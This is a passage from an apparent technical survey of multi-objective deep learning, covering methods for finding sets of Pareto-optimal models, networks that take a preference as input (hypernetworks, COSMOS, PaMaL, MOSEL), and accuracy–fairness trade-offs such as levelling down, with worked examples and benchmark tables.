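(R − a1)(R − a2) + (R − b1)(a2 − b2)

Lowering a1 by a small amount raises the hypervolume by R − a2 times that amount, and lowering a2 raises it by b1 − a1 times that amount. The model with losses (a1, a2) therefore takes an ordinary gradient step on a weighted sum of its two losses, and the weight on the second loss depends on the other model's first loss, b1.

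For example, two models could start at θ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5 with the reference point (4, 4). The model at 0.5 gets a weight of 1.75 on f1 and 2 on f2. Its gradients are 1 and −3, so the weighted gradient is −4.25 and gradient descent increases θ. Training ends with the models at about 0.69 and 1.31, and the hypervolume rises from 10.06 to 10.88. With the reference point (10, 10), they would end at about 0.45 and 1.55. The user no longer has to choose vectors, but the reference point influences the trade-offs.

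A small change in the losses of a clearly dominated model leaves the hypervolume unchanged. The model's hypervolume gradient is therefore zero, so training needs another rule to start updating the model. Chen and colleagues describe fast algorithms for computing these gradients, which handle two to four objectives.

MOO-SVGD spreads the models by making them repel one another. It adapts Stein variational gradient descent, a method for spreading sample points over a probability distribution. The update for model i is

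dᵢ = Σⱼ [κ(f(θᵢ), f(θⱼ)) gⱼ* + μ ∇κ(f(θᵢ), f(θⱼ))]

Here gⱼ* is MGDA's update for model j, and the gradient ∇ is with respect to θᵢ. The kernel κ is a measure of similarity that is 1 if two models have the same losses and falls towards 0 as the losses move apart. A step against dᵢ follows the MGDA updates of similar models and also reduces the similarity. (The survey prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would pull the models together.)

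The usual kernel is exp(−r²/(2h²)), where r is the distance between two loss vectors. In loss space, its repulsion is strongest at r = h and zero at r = 0, so identical models never separate. The width h must also suit the units of the losses. In a test by Chen and colleagues, hypervolume gradients and MOO-SVGD both produced varied trade-offs after 5,000 iterations on a standard problem, while MGDA's solutions varied little.

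### Spacing the models evenly

Evenly spaced vectors usually don't give evenly spaced models. For the two quadratics, PMGDA's rule maps the vectors (0, 1), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0) to θ = 0, 0.73, 1, 1.27 and 2. The distances between neighbouring loss vectors are 2.45, 0.76, 0.76 and 2.45, so the models cluster in the middle. *UMOEA/D* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that evenly spaced vectors do give evenly spaced models in special cases, such as a test problem whose losses are proportional to the vector's entries.

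GMOOAR uses an inner optimisation to train a model for each vector and an outer one to adjust the vectors. The outer optimisation increases either the hypervolume of the resulting losses or how evenly they are spread.

UMOD, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Gliding over the Pareto Front with Uniform Designs*, maximises the smallest distance between any two models' losses. In the example, this gives θ = 0, 0.45, 1, 1.55 and 2, with a distance of 1.61 between all neighbours. Reaching θ = 0.45 requires a vector of about (0.08, 0.92) under PMGDA's rule, which would be hard to guess in advance. UMOD repeats three steps:

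1. It trains a model for each current vector with a Tchebycheff function that divides each loss by its preference instead of multiplying.
2. It fits a small network that predicts the losses for any vector.
3. It uses these predictions to move the vectors so that the closest models are further apart.

Without the small network, measuring the effect of each change to a vector would require training another model. If the network's predictions are off by at most ε, the smallest distance found with it is within 2ε of the best possible.

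Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the ideal set of models for this objective covers the front well. The largest distance from any point on the front to its nearest model is at most four times the smallest possible for a set of that size. With two objectives, the set includes both ends of the front, and neighbouring models are equally far apart. These results assume a connected front and models that lie exactly on it, which training a deep network can't guarantee. The distances also depend on the units of the losses.

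### A few models for many objectives

With hundreds of objectives, such as one for each user, covering the whole front is impractical. It may be enough to train a few models so that each objective has at least one model that serves it well. Tchebycheff set scalarization, also called the few-for-many approach, minimises the worst loss after assigning each objective to its best model:

minimise over θ1, …, θn: max over i of (min over k of fᵢ(θk))

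The sum-of-minimum method replaces the maximum with a sum, which favours the majority of objectives over the one that is worst off. Suppose five objectives have the form (θ − c)², where c is 0 for three of them, 1 for the fourth and 3 for the fifth. With two models, the sum is smallest at θ = 0.25 and θ = 3, which leaves the fourth objective with a loss of 0.56. The maximum is smallest at, for example, θ = 0.5 and θ = 3, where no loss exceeds 0.25.

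In either version, a model that is not the best for any objective gets no gradient, so it is not updated. A third method, MosT, alternates between training the models with MGDA and assigning objectives to them by optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets with the smallest total penalty.

### Cost and the choice of vectors

The table compares the cost of training ten models on three objectives, if all the losses for a model use the same minibatch.

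| Method | Backward passes per step, all models | Data shared between models | Main choice for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 10 | none | weights |
| Pareto MTL, EPO, PMGDA and FERERO | 30 | none | vectors or constraints |
| Hypervolume gradients | 10 | 30 loss values per step | reference point |
| MOO-SVGD | 30 | 10 full-size updates per step | kernel width and repulsion strength |
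| UMOD | 10, over several rounds | 30 loss values per round | scale of the losses |

Ten models, each with a billion 16-bit parameters, take up 20 GB in total. If the vectors are fixed, one machine can train the models one after another, or ten machines can train them in parallel without communicating. Chen and colleagues point out that independent runs also can't benefit from each other's training. EPO's tracing avoids this by starting each model from the previous one, but the models must then be trained in sequence.

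Hypervolume gradients need the current losses of all the models, which separate machines can exchange easily. MOO-SVGD needs every model's full update at each step, which adds up to another 20 GB.

Choosing vectors is difficult because the user doesn't yet know which ratios are attainable. In experiments by Chen, Saif and colleagues on image datasets, some requested ratios were unattainable, and every method ended far from them. The researchers got closer to the requested trade-offs when they used more flexible constraints.

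With two objectives, training one model on each objective alone estimates both ends of the front. In the example with the irremovable error, the two models would have losses (1, 4) and (5, 0), so the user would know not to ask for a model whose f2 is more than four times its f1. The two runs also give the range of each loss, so the user can put the losses on a common scale before choosing vectors.

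## Can one network cover the whole range of trade-offs?

A finite set of models leaves gaps on the Pareto front, and filling each gap takes another training run. Several methods instead train one network, or a compact family of networks, that supplies a model for any preference vector. The user can choose a trade-off after training and change it later.

### The training loop

Let φ stand for everything that training adjusts, and θ(α; φ) for the model that belongs to the preference vector α. Nearly all the methods repeat four steps:

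1. Draw a random preference vector α.
2. Produce the model θ(α; φ).
3. Compute its losses on a minibatch and combine them with a method for finding a single solution, usually a weighted sum with weights α.
4. Update φ by one gradient step.

Training therefore minimises the combined loss averaged over both the data and the preference vectors.

The vectors usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which covers non-negative numbers that sum to one. A concentration parameter of 1 makes all vectors equally likely, lower values favour vectors that put most of the weight on one objective, and higher values favour balanced ones.

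The loop has the same weaknesses as the method used in step 3. *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (2022) shows that when the front is concave, training with a weighted sum finds only solutions near the front's two ends. The paper's method draws several vectors at each step and maximises the hypervolume of the resulting models. EPO and the Tchebycheff function from earlier sections can also be used in step 3.

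### Networks that output other networks

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another network, the target. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) used a small hypernetwork with two hidden layers for their method, Pareto HyperNetworks (PHN). The hypernetwork takes α as input, and separate output layers produce the weight matrices of the target, which then processes the data as usual. One version of PHN uses a weighted sum and another uses EPO.

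On images of two overlapping digits, the weighted-sum version of PHN trained in 12 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for one ordinary model and 45 for five. Its hypervolume was 2.90 with 25 preference vectors, against 2.85 for the five ordinary models. Using more vectors favours PHN, but its score was the same with only the five vectors that the ordinary models used. On the NYUv2 indoor images, also with five vectors, the ordinary models scored higher, at 3.55 against 3.49 for PHN.

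Navon and colleagues also tested preference vectors far from those used in training, on the seven torques of the SARCOS robotics dataset. Hypervolume hardly changed, from 0.7337 for vectors like those in training to 0.7336 for distant ones. The score for how closely the losses matched the requested ratio, where 1 is an exact match, was only 0.163 for vectors like those in training and 0.158 for distant ones. The hypernetwork therefore handled distant vectors about as well as familiar ones, but it did not match the requested ratio precisely for either.

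The main drawback is size, because an output layer fed by 100 hidden units needs about 100 weights for every parameter it generates. Chunking reduces the number of weights by generating the target network in pieces, reusing the same output matrices with a different learned input for each piece. With chunking, PHN generated the parameters of ResNet18, an image network with 11.4 million parameters. PHN had about a fiftieth as many trainable parameters as five separate networks and achieved a similar or better hypervolume.

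### Networks that take the preference as an input

COSMOS, from Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, keeps one set of weights and appends α to the input data. For images, a small module turns α into extra image channels. Because a weighted sum alone gave a narrow front, the method adds a penalty and minimises

α·f − λ (α·f) / (‖α‖ ‖f‖)

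Here f is the vector of losses. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between f and α, so a larger λ pulls f towards the direction of α. On CelebA, training an 18-million-parameter network this way took 7% longer than training it on a single task. *COS-DPO* (2024) reuses the penalty to fine-tune language models.

The two terms use α in opposite ways, because the cosine treats it as a direction for the losses, as Pareto MTL does. For the two quadratics with α = (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sum alone has its minimum at θ = 0.4. With λ = 8, the value used for the overlapping digits, the minimum moves to θ ≈ 1.22, where the losses are about (1.49, 0.61), so the objective with the larger preference now has the larger loss.

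The penalty can also make training raise a loss. The gradient of the COSMOS objective is a weighted sum of the losses' gradients, but the penalty can make some weights negative. With the same α and λ and losses of (0.2, 0.8), the weights are about −7.5 and 2.3, so a small step against this gradient can increase f1. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, prove that if λ is too large, COSMOS can settle at points that are not Pareto-stationary. This is unlikely to matter on the COSMOS paper's fairness datasets, where λ = 0.01. With two objectives and this λ, a weight can be negative only if the loss vector is shorter than about 0.014.

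FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) brings in the preference at a later layer. A small module computes two numbers from α for each feature channel c, and the layer changes the channel's values from u to

u′ = γc(α) u + βc(α)

A channel that helps only the first task can then have a large γ when α1 is large and a γ near zero when α1 is small. Chen and colleagues consider this more effective than adding α to the input.

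### Mixing sets of weights

PaMaL (Pareto Manifold Learning), from Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022), in *Pareto Manifold Learning*, trains one full set of weights θi for each objective and mixes them:

θ(α) = α1 θ1 + … + αm θm

Training applies the same α to the losses, so the first set of weights learns mostly from the first objective. For the two quadratics, training would find the endpoints 0 and 2. Mixing these gives θ = 2α2, which is exactly the weighted-sum solution for every preference vector.

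Mixing is exact in this way whenever the losses are quadratics with the same curvature matrix, because the minimiser of their weighted sum is then the same weighted average of their separate minimisers. If we multiply f1 by 10, mixing the endpoints still covers the Pareto set, but the mixture for a given preference generally no longer minimises the corresponding weighted sum. With equal weights, mixing still gives θ = 1, while the weighted sum is now minimised at θ = 0.18.

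With two parameters, mixing can miss the Pareto set itself. Consider the losses

f1 = x² + 10y² and f2 = 10(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The two losses are minimised at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both equal 2.75 at the midpoint. At the equal-weight solution, about (0.91, 0.09), both are only 0.91. The Pareto set is the curve y = x/(100 − 99x), which a straight line meets at no more than two points. So even if training moves the endpoints, at most two of the models on the line between them can be Pareto-optimal, unless the endpoints coincide and there is only one model.

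Averaging the weights of two good, separately trained neural networks can also produce a useless one, because their hidden units may be in different orders. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping the two units does not change the output, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. PaMaL reduces this risk by training the mixtures themselves.

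Dimitriadis and colleagues conjecture that large networks have Pareto sets that a straight line can cover. They prove that, for any finite list of continuous functions, some ReLU network has two sets of weights whose mixtures approximate every function on the list. The theorem does not limit the network's size, nor does it show that training finds those weights or that the mixing proportions match the user's preferences. During training, PaMaL can therefore draw several preference vectors for each minibatch and penalise cases where a model closer to a task's own endpoint has a higher loss on that task than a model farther away.

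On Cityscapes street scenes, PaMaL scored 70.35 for labelling objects, close to the 70.96 of a network trained only on that task. It also matched the absolute depth error of a network trained only on depth, 0.0141. Training with equal task weights gave 70.12 and 0.0192. PaMaL's figures are the best among several sampled mixtures, whereas equal weighting produced one model per run.

LORPMAN, from *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024), avoids storing a full set of weights per objective. For each weight matrix, it learns a shared base θ0 and a small addition for each objective:

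θ(α) = θ0 + s (α1 B1A1 + … + αm BmAm)

Each Bi is a tall, narrow matrix and each Ai a short, wide one, so together they have far fewer parameters than a full matrix. The constant s sets the size of the additions. For 40 objectives and a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, PaMaL needs 40 million parameters, while LORPMAN with additions of rank 8 needs 1.64 million. Chen and colleagues describe a later version that shares the narrow matrices among the objectives. In this example, that would cut the additions from 640,000 parameters to fewer than 19,000. The mixed models still vary linearly with α, so a curved Pareto set remains a problem. A later section covers related methods for language models, including Panacea and weight merging.

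### Parameter counts for one network

The table compares the designs on LeNet, a small image network, with two tasks. The count for PaMaL covers two copies of the network. MOSEL, which the next part describes, uses a FiLM layer.

| Design | Parameters | Relative to one LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| One LeNet with fixed weights on the losses | 42,350 | 1 |
| COSMOS | 43,058 | 1.02 |
| MOSEL | 46,670 | 1.10 |
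| PaMaL | 84,700 | 2 |
| Five separate models | 211,750 | 5 |
| PHN without chunking | about 3,243,000 | 77 |

More parameters do not guarantee a wider choice of models. Dimitriadis and colleagues tuned PHN and COSMOS on overlapping digits and on census data. They found that PHN's models varied little and that COSMOS's mapping from preferences to models was mostly invalid. They point out that the original papers trained for at least 100 epochs and plotted losses instead of accuracy. The opposing terms in COSMOS's objective may also have contributed to its poor results.

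At inference, PHN, PaMaL and LORPMAN have to build a new set of weights for each preference, but the resulting model runs as fast as an ordinary one. COSMOS and MOSEL use the same weights for every preference, so one batch can serve users with different preferences.

### MOSEL

MOSEL (Multi-Objective Stackelberg Efficient Learning) splits a network in two. The lower part, with parameters θ, turns the data into features without using the preference α. For images, a FiLM layer then adjusts the features according to α, and the upper part, with parameters φ, makes the predictions. In LeNet, the split comes after the convolutional layers. In general, Celik and colleagues recommend giving the last 20–25% of a network's blocks to the upper part.

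MOSEL draws one random preference vector for each minibatch. It combines the losses with either a weighted sum or the smooth Tchebycheff function, runs one backward pass and updates both parts at once. The lower part's learning rate is usually ten times the upper part's.

The table gives hypervolumes for test errors as a share of the largest possible value. For the fairness datasets (the last four rows), the second objective is the difference between groups in how often the model correctly predicts a positive outcome. The threshold method trains an ordinary classifier, then sets a separate decision threshold for each group.

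| Dataset | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, smooth Tchebycheff | COSMOS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 0.441 | 0.426 | 0.418 | 0.425 (PCGrad) |
| Two items of clothing | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.177 | 0.179 (PCGrad) |
| One of each | 0.376 | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.401 (PCGrad) |
| CelebA, two attributes | 0.531 | 0.556 | 0.536 | 0.536 (single-task networks) |
| Adult | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 (thresholds) |
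| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 (thresholds) |
| Default | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 (thresholds) |
| FairFace | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 (thresholds) |

One of the two MOSEL versions came first on four of the eight datasets. MOSEL's clearest win over COSMOS was on FairFace, a set of face photographs, where on average only two of COSMOS's 25 models were not dominated by another. The two methods were fairly close on the other datasets. PCGrad beat MOSEL on two of the image datasets, even though its scores come from only five models, one per preference.

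Celik and colleagues also compare single models. On the two digits, MOSEL with a weighted sum reached accuracies of 91.9% and 90.1%, compared with 91.3% and 89.5% for equal weights. However, they used test errors to choose MOSEL's model from its Pareto front, and equal weights gave them no such choice of models, so the lead of 0.6 points on each digit is weak evidence that MOSEL is better.

The evidence on computation is stronger. On CelebA, training with equal weights took about 248 minutes. MOSEL's time was within about 10–20% of that, and it added 672 parameters to 17.5 million. COSMOS took 1.1 times as long as equal weights, Nash-MTL 2.4 times and MGDA 3.0 times. PCGrad took 9.8 times as long for five runs, or about twice as long per run. On the smaller image datasets, MOSEL took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as equal weights. Small differences mean little, because the jobs ran on whatever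 machines the cluster assigned. For example, on FairFace, two versions of MOSEL that do almost the same work took 0.7 and 1.2 times as long as an ordinary classifier.

Random preferences may help multi-task learning. In a simplified model of early training, each step multiplies a feature's strength by its usefulness under the current weights. Suppose the weight on task A alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean of the factors for a feature that only task A needs is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. A feature that is equally useful to both tasks keeps the same factor, so random weights favour shared features. This effect comes from the sampling, not from the split, so COSMOS should benefit too. Celik and colleagues note that one of the assumptions generally fails in fairness problems.

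### How far MOSEL's theorem reaches

Celik and colleagues treat training as a two-level problem. The inner level finds the lower part that minimises the combined loss for a given upper part, and the outer level finds the best upper part given how the lower part responds. They prove that any exact solution is Pareto-stationary. At a solution, the gradient of the combined loss is zero with respect to both parts. This gradient is a sum of the objectives' gradients with the same positive weights for both parts, so dividing by the total weight gives a weighted average equal to zero, as Pareto stationarity requires.

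In practice, training updates both parts at once instead of solving the inner problem before each outer step. To justify this, the paper relies on a game-theory result that guarantees local convergence if the upper part learns much more slowly. The difference is less serious than it looks because both levels minimise the same loss. The two-level problem is therefore the same as minimising over all the parameters together, and MOSEL's updates are ordinary gradient descent with two learning rates. The proof would apply equally to COSMOS without its penalty.

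A more serious gap is that the theorem requires a single θ and φ to give a zero gradient for every preference vector, while training only brings the gradient of the average loss towards zero. In the example with the curved Pareto set, the best straight-line family has a zero average gradient, but at most two of its models are Pareto-stationary. The solution the theorem assumes doesn't exist there. Navon and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for hypernetworks, but report that training avoided such bad solutions in practice. A more flexible upper part should reduce the error in MOSEL, but the theorem doesn't bound the remaining error. The hypervolumes and error rates in the experiments don't measure stationarity.

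Pareto stationarity also does not guarantee that a network responds to preferences. For the two quadratics, a network that ignores α and always returns θ = 1 is Pareto-stationary for every α.

### When the preference barely changes the output

This failure can also occur in practice. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, MOSEL with a weighted sum had a hypervolume of 0.920 on the training objectives when the Dirichlet concentration was 0.5, but only 0.164 when it was 1.2. At 1.2, the fairness gap was 0.335 for the most accurate model and 0.324 for the fairest, whereas the fairest model at 0.5 had a gap of 0.007. A higher concentration makes extreme preferences rarer, so a network that doesn't respond to them is penalized less. The smooth Tchebycheff version had a hypervolume of at least 0.92 at both settings.

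Similar outputs can also mean that there is little to trade off. On the images of two items of clothing, one of MOSEL's two most extreme models had error rates of 17.0% and 18.7% on the two items, and the other had 17.4% and 17.8%. Training one model on each objective alone would help show whether the front is narrow or the network is failing to respond to the preference.

In some designs, certain objectives cannot vary with the preference. Ruchte and Grabocka give the example of a penalty on the size of the network's weights. COSMOS uses the same weights for every preference, so the penalty never changes.

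### Many objectives and broken fronts

Random sampling covers the preferences more thinly as objectives are added. A grid of preference vectors in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. With uniform sampling, one objective gets more than half the weight in three quarters of the vectors for three objectives, but in only 2% for ten. The network is then rarely trained for users who care mainly about one objective. A lower concentration parameter produces more such vectors but fewer balanced ones.

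Tests with ten objectives provide little evidence about coverage. With equal preferences across ten CelebA attributes, COSMOS had a higher error than separate networks on nine of them. MOSEL's training time stayed roughly constant up to ten attributes, but Celik and colleagues evaluated only the model closest to zero loss on every task, partly because hypervolume takes too long to compute for so many objectives.

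There is also little theory on how closely a network of a given size can approximate the Pareto set. Navon and colleagues show that near a solution where the weighted loss curves in every direction, the best parameters change smoothly with the loss weights, so a large enough hypernetwork can represent that part of the mapping. This result is local, and it doesn't establish how large the hypernetwork must be or whether training will find the mapping.

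The network's output changes continuously with α, so if the front consists of separate pieces, a network that covers two of them must also produce dominated models for some values of α in between. *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* found that PHN with EPO avoided these models but covered only part of such a front. The weighted-sum and hypervolume versions covered more of it but produced some dominated models, which a user can filter out.

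## What happens when one of the objectives is fairness?

A lender's classifier can be accurate overall and still reject qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. If fairness is a second objective, the methods from earlier sections can trade it against accuracy. The result depends heavily on how fairness is defined, and a model that is Pareto-optimal under one definition can be dominated under another.

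### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of every group. Equalised odds requires it to accept the same share of qualified people in every group, and also the same share of unqualified people. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition on qualified people. If ŷ = 1 means that the classifier accepts someone and y = 1 means that the person is qualified, the two main definitions are

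demographic parity: P(ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(ŷ = 1 | group B)

equalised odds: P(ŷ = 1 | y, group A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The table shows a classifier's decisions on 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 20 | |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 |
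| All applicants accepted | 56 of 100 (56%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 24 points |

This classifier satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 24 percentage points. A perfect classifier would accept 60% of group A and 20% of group B, which would widen the gap to 40 points. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, note that perfect prediction always satisfies equalised odds but may never satisfy demographic parity. A useless classifier that tosses a coin for each applicant satisfies both criteria.

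### Why training needs a substitute

A classifier usually computes a score for each person and accepts those with a positive score. A small change in the parameters rarely moves a score across zero, so the acceptance rates stay the same and their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore replaces the jump from rejection to acceptance with a smooth function φ of the score and measures

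| mean of φ(score) in group A − mean of φ(score) in group B |

The simplest choice is φ(s) = s. The measure is then proportional to the covariance between group and score, and it is convex for a linear model.

This substitute can improve while the decisions stay the same. Suppose four people in group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and 1. The classifier accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B, and the substitute is 0.5. If training raises the last score in group B from 1 to 3, both groups have a mean of zero and the substitute falls to zero, which would indicate perfect fairness, but the gap in acceptance rates is still 50 percentage points.

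In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trace this error to people whose scores are far from the decision boundary, like the two with scores of −3 and 3. They recommend functions that stay between 0 and 1, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which limit any one person's influence and make the measure more stable. In the example, the sigmoid gives a final gap of 0.12. A sigmoid five times as steep gives 0.49, close to the true 0.50, but its slope at a score of 1 is about a sixth of the first sigmoid's, so the training signal there is weaker. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) derives limits on how far the true violation can differ from such a substitute.

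### Penalties, constraints and group errors

A fairness penalty adds a multiple of an unfairness measure to the overall loss. A fairness constraint sets an upper bound on the measure, which training can enforce with a Lagrange multiplier. A third formulation uses no such measure and makes each group's error a separate objective.

penalty: minimise f(θ) + ρ F(θ)

constraint: minimise f(θ) subject to F(θ) ≤ ε

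group errors: minimise (e_A(θ), e_B(θ))

Suppose one model has error rates of 10% for group A and 25% for group B, and a second model has 25% for both. The second model has equal error rates, but it is worse for group A and no better for group B.

If the objectives are overall error and the gap between groups, neither model dominates the other, because the first has 17.5% error and a 15-point gap while the second has 25% error and no gap. The first model does dominate the second if the objectives are the two group errors. A penalty on the gap with weight ρ selects the second model when ρ is above 0.5, and a constraint that the gap be less than 15 points rules out the first.

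Philosophers and lawyers call this outcome levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that it comes from maximising accuracy while enforcing equality. When training can't improve the model's performance on the worse-off group any further, the only way left to close the gap is to reduce its performance on the better-off group. The paper notes that levelling down may not occur if a model is too inflexible to treat the groups differently.

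*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) treats each group's error as an objective and selects the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest worst-group error. Both models above have a worst-group error of 25%, so the minimax rule alone would not distinguish them, but requiring Pareto optimality selects the first.

The minimax model that Martinez and colleagues choose is at least as good for every group as any model with equal errors. An equal-error model has the same error e for every group. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group error, so none of its groups has an error above e. If a policy demands equal errors, a developer can start from the minimax model and worsen its predictions for the groups with lower errors. Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers.

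With two groups, the minimax model also has the smallest gap in error of any model on the Pareto front. With three groups, it may not. For example, errors of (25%, 15%, 31%) have a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than errors of (10%, 20%, 30%), but the worst-off group has a higher error.

The method adjusts the weights in a weighted sum of the group losses and doesn't need a person's group at prediction time. The claim that such sums reach the whole Pareto front assumes that, for any two networks, another network can produce any average of their predictions. This assumption is reasonable for networks of unlimited size but not for a network of fixed size.

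### Image classifiers that became worse for everyone

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme problem than in the example above. They compared ordinary training with existing fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties, on the CelebA faces. Gender was the protected group, and results were averaged over 13 attributes. All the fairness methods reduced accuracy for both groups, but the better-off group lost more, so the measured gap shrank.

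In their explanation, large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, so both groups have nearly zero training error and a fairness constraint on the training data has nothing left to correct. The unfairness appears on new images, because the network generalises less well for one group than for the other. Merely making predictions noisier still reduces the gap, since random predictions satisfy equalised odds.

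Zietlow and colleagues generated varied synthetic training images. With 10,000 real images, this raised accuracy for the worse-off gender from 85.68% to 85.91% and overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.58%. The gap in equal opportunity, the usual fairness measure, grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so by that measure the model became less fair even though accuracy improved slightly for both groups.

A real trade-off appeared when they split each gender by the true value of the attribute, making four groups. With 160,000 images, generating extra examples for whichever group was doing worst raised the lowest group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. These results support reporting the worst-off group's error alongside any gap between groups.

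### Tracing a front between accuracy and fairness

Liu and Vicente were among the first to compute a whole accuracy–fairness front with gradients. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with the squared covariance as the fairness objective. Their algorithm starts with five random models and runs MGDA with minibatch gradients several times from each. The gradients are noisy, so these runs end at different models. The algorithm discards the dominated models and repeats until it has 1,500 models or reaches a step limit.

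They compared it with a fairness constraint set at different bounds and found that other models dominated 70–80% of the resulting points. The problem is convex, so exact solutions should generally be Pareto-optimal. The dominated points therefore probably reflect an imprecise solver rather than a weakness of constraints.

In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for specific points on a neural network's Pareto front. Their method, CPT, takes a requested ratio between a smooth equalised-odds loss and the classification loss. If the current ratio is too far from the requested one, CPT reduces only the loss that is too large. Otherwise it applies MGDA to the two losses and a third term that measures the distance from the requested ratio.

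A minibatch may contain nobody from some groups, so CPT computes MGDA's weights from moving averages of the gradients, much as MoCo does. It also ignores the gradients of parameters with small values, on the assumption that these gradients are mostly noise.

The table gives test results on Jigsaw, a set of online comments that the network labels as toxic or not. The gap is the sum of each racial group's differences from the overall true-positive and false-positive rates, so lower is better.

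| Fairness loss : classification loss | CPT accuracy | CPT gap | EPO accuracy | EPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 73.2 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 : 2 | 72.5 | 5.3 | 74.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 : 1 | 72.1 | 3.5 | 73.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 : 3 | 71.4 | 2.8 | 73.7 | 5.1 |
| 1 : 2 | 70.8 | 2.6 | 73.4 | 4.8 |
| 1 : 3 | 69.8 | 2.6 | 73.1 | 5.5 |

CPT's accuracy and gap both fall steadily as the request moves towards fairness, while EPO's gap follows no clear order. CPT therefore gives users better control, and it also reaches much smaller gaps. When the request favours accuracy, EPO's models are better on both measures. This partly contradicts the paper's claim that EPO's advantage there disappears on test data.

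CPT and EPO reached almost the same hypervolume, with 0.73 and 0.72 on Jigsaw, and 0.54 and 0.53 on a set of biographies from which the network predicts occupations. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across its four runs, so these differences are weak evidence that CPT is better. Without gradient pruning, CPT's hypervolume fell to 0.71 on Jigsaw but rose to 0.55 on the biographies. The weighted sum reached only 0.53 on Jigsaw and 0.29 on the biographies. With the strongest preference for fairness, its accuracy on Jigsaw fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

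### Choosing the fairest efficient model

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, combine group errors with a fairness measure. Their method, BADR, considers only models that minimise a weighted sum of the group losses, and searches for the weights that give the fairest one:

minimise over λ: F(θ(λ)), where θ(λ) minimises λ1 f1(θ) + … + λm fm(θ)

Here fᵢ is the loss on group i. If these losses are strongly convex, every θ(λ) is Pareto-optimal for the groups, so BADR can't reach fairness by levelling down. Training with a fairness penalty doesn't guarantee this, and on three samples of US employment data, the models moved well away from the Pareto front of group losses as the penalty increased.

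Changing λ affects F only through the trained model, so BADR needs second derivatives to estimate the effect. Its large-scale version avoids retraining the model for each new λ by updating the model, an auxiliary vector and λ together. The search can still end at a poor local minimum, because F had several even with two groups.

On 102 datasets, BADR's average test unfairness, measured by whether similar people receive similar predictions, was 0.295, compared with 0.343 for equal group weights and 0.337 for minimising the worst group's loss (minimax). Accuracy was 76.3% for BADR and minimax, and 76.4% for equal weights. Choosing a better point on the group front therefore improved fairness somewhat with almost no loss of accuracy. However, Tanji and colleagues tested only linear models, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the non-convex losses of deep networks.

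### Changing the trade-off after training

A change in the law or company policy may require a fairer model after deployment. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) builds on FairBayes, a version of the threshold method from the previous section. FairBayes adjusts a trained classifier for demographic parity with a single number, t. For two equally large groups, the thresholds on the predicted probability are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. A quick search finds the smallest adjustment that brings the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates within the permitted limit.

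The GFB method trains the network so that accuracy recovers quickly as the fairness limit is relaxed. Suppose demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.6 for group A. As the limit relaxes, the threshold falls towards 0.5 and the classifier accepts more people. For someone with a 58% chance of being qualified, accepting is correct 58% of the time and rejecting 42%, so accepting them gains 16 percentage points. For someone at 51%, the gain is only 2 points. GFB therefore moves predictions that lie between 0.5 and the fairest threshold closer to that threshold. A second term in the loss keeps the predictions accurate.

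The table compares hypervolumes computed from accuracy and the demographic parity gap, averaged over five runs. FairBiNN, like EPO, trains a separate model for each trade-off, whereas YOTO, like MOSEL, takes the trade-off as an input.

| Dataset | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN | FairBayes | YOTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
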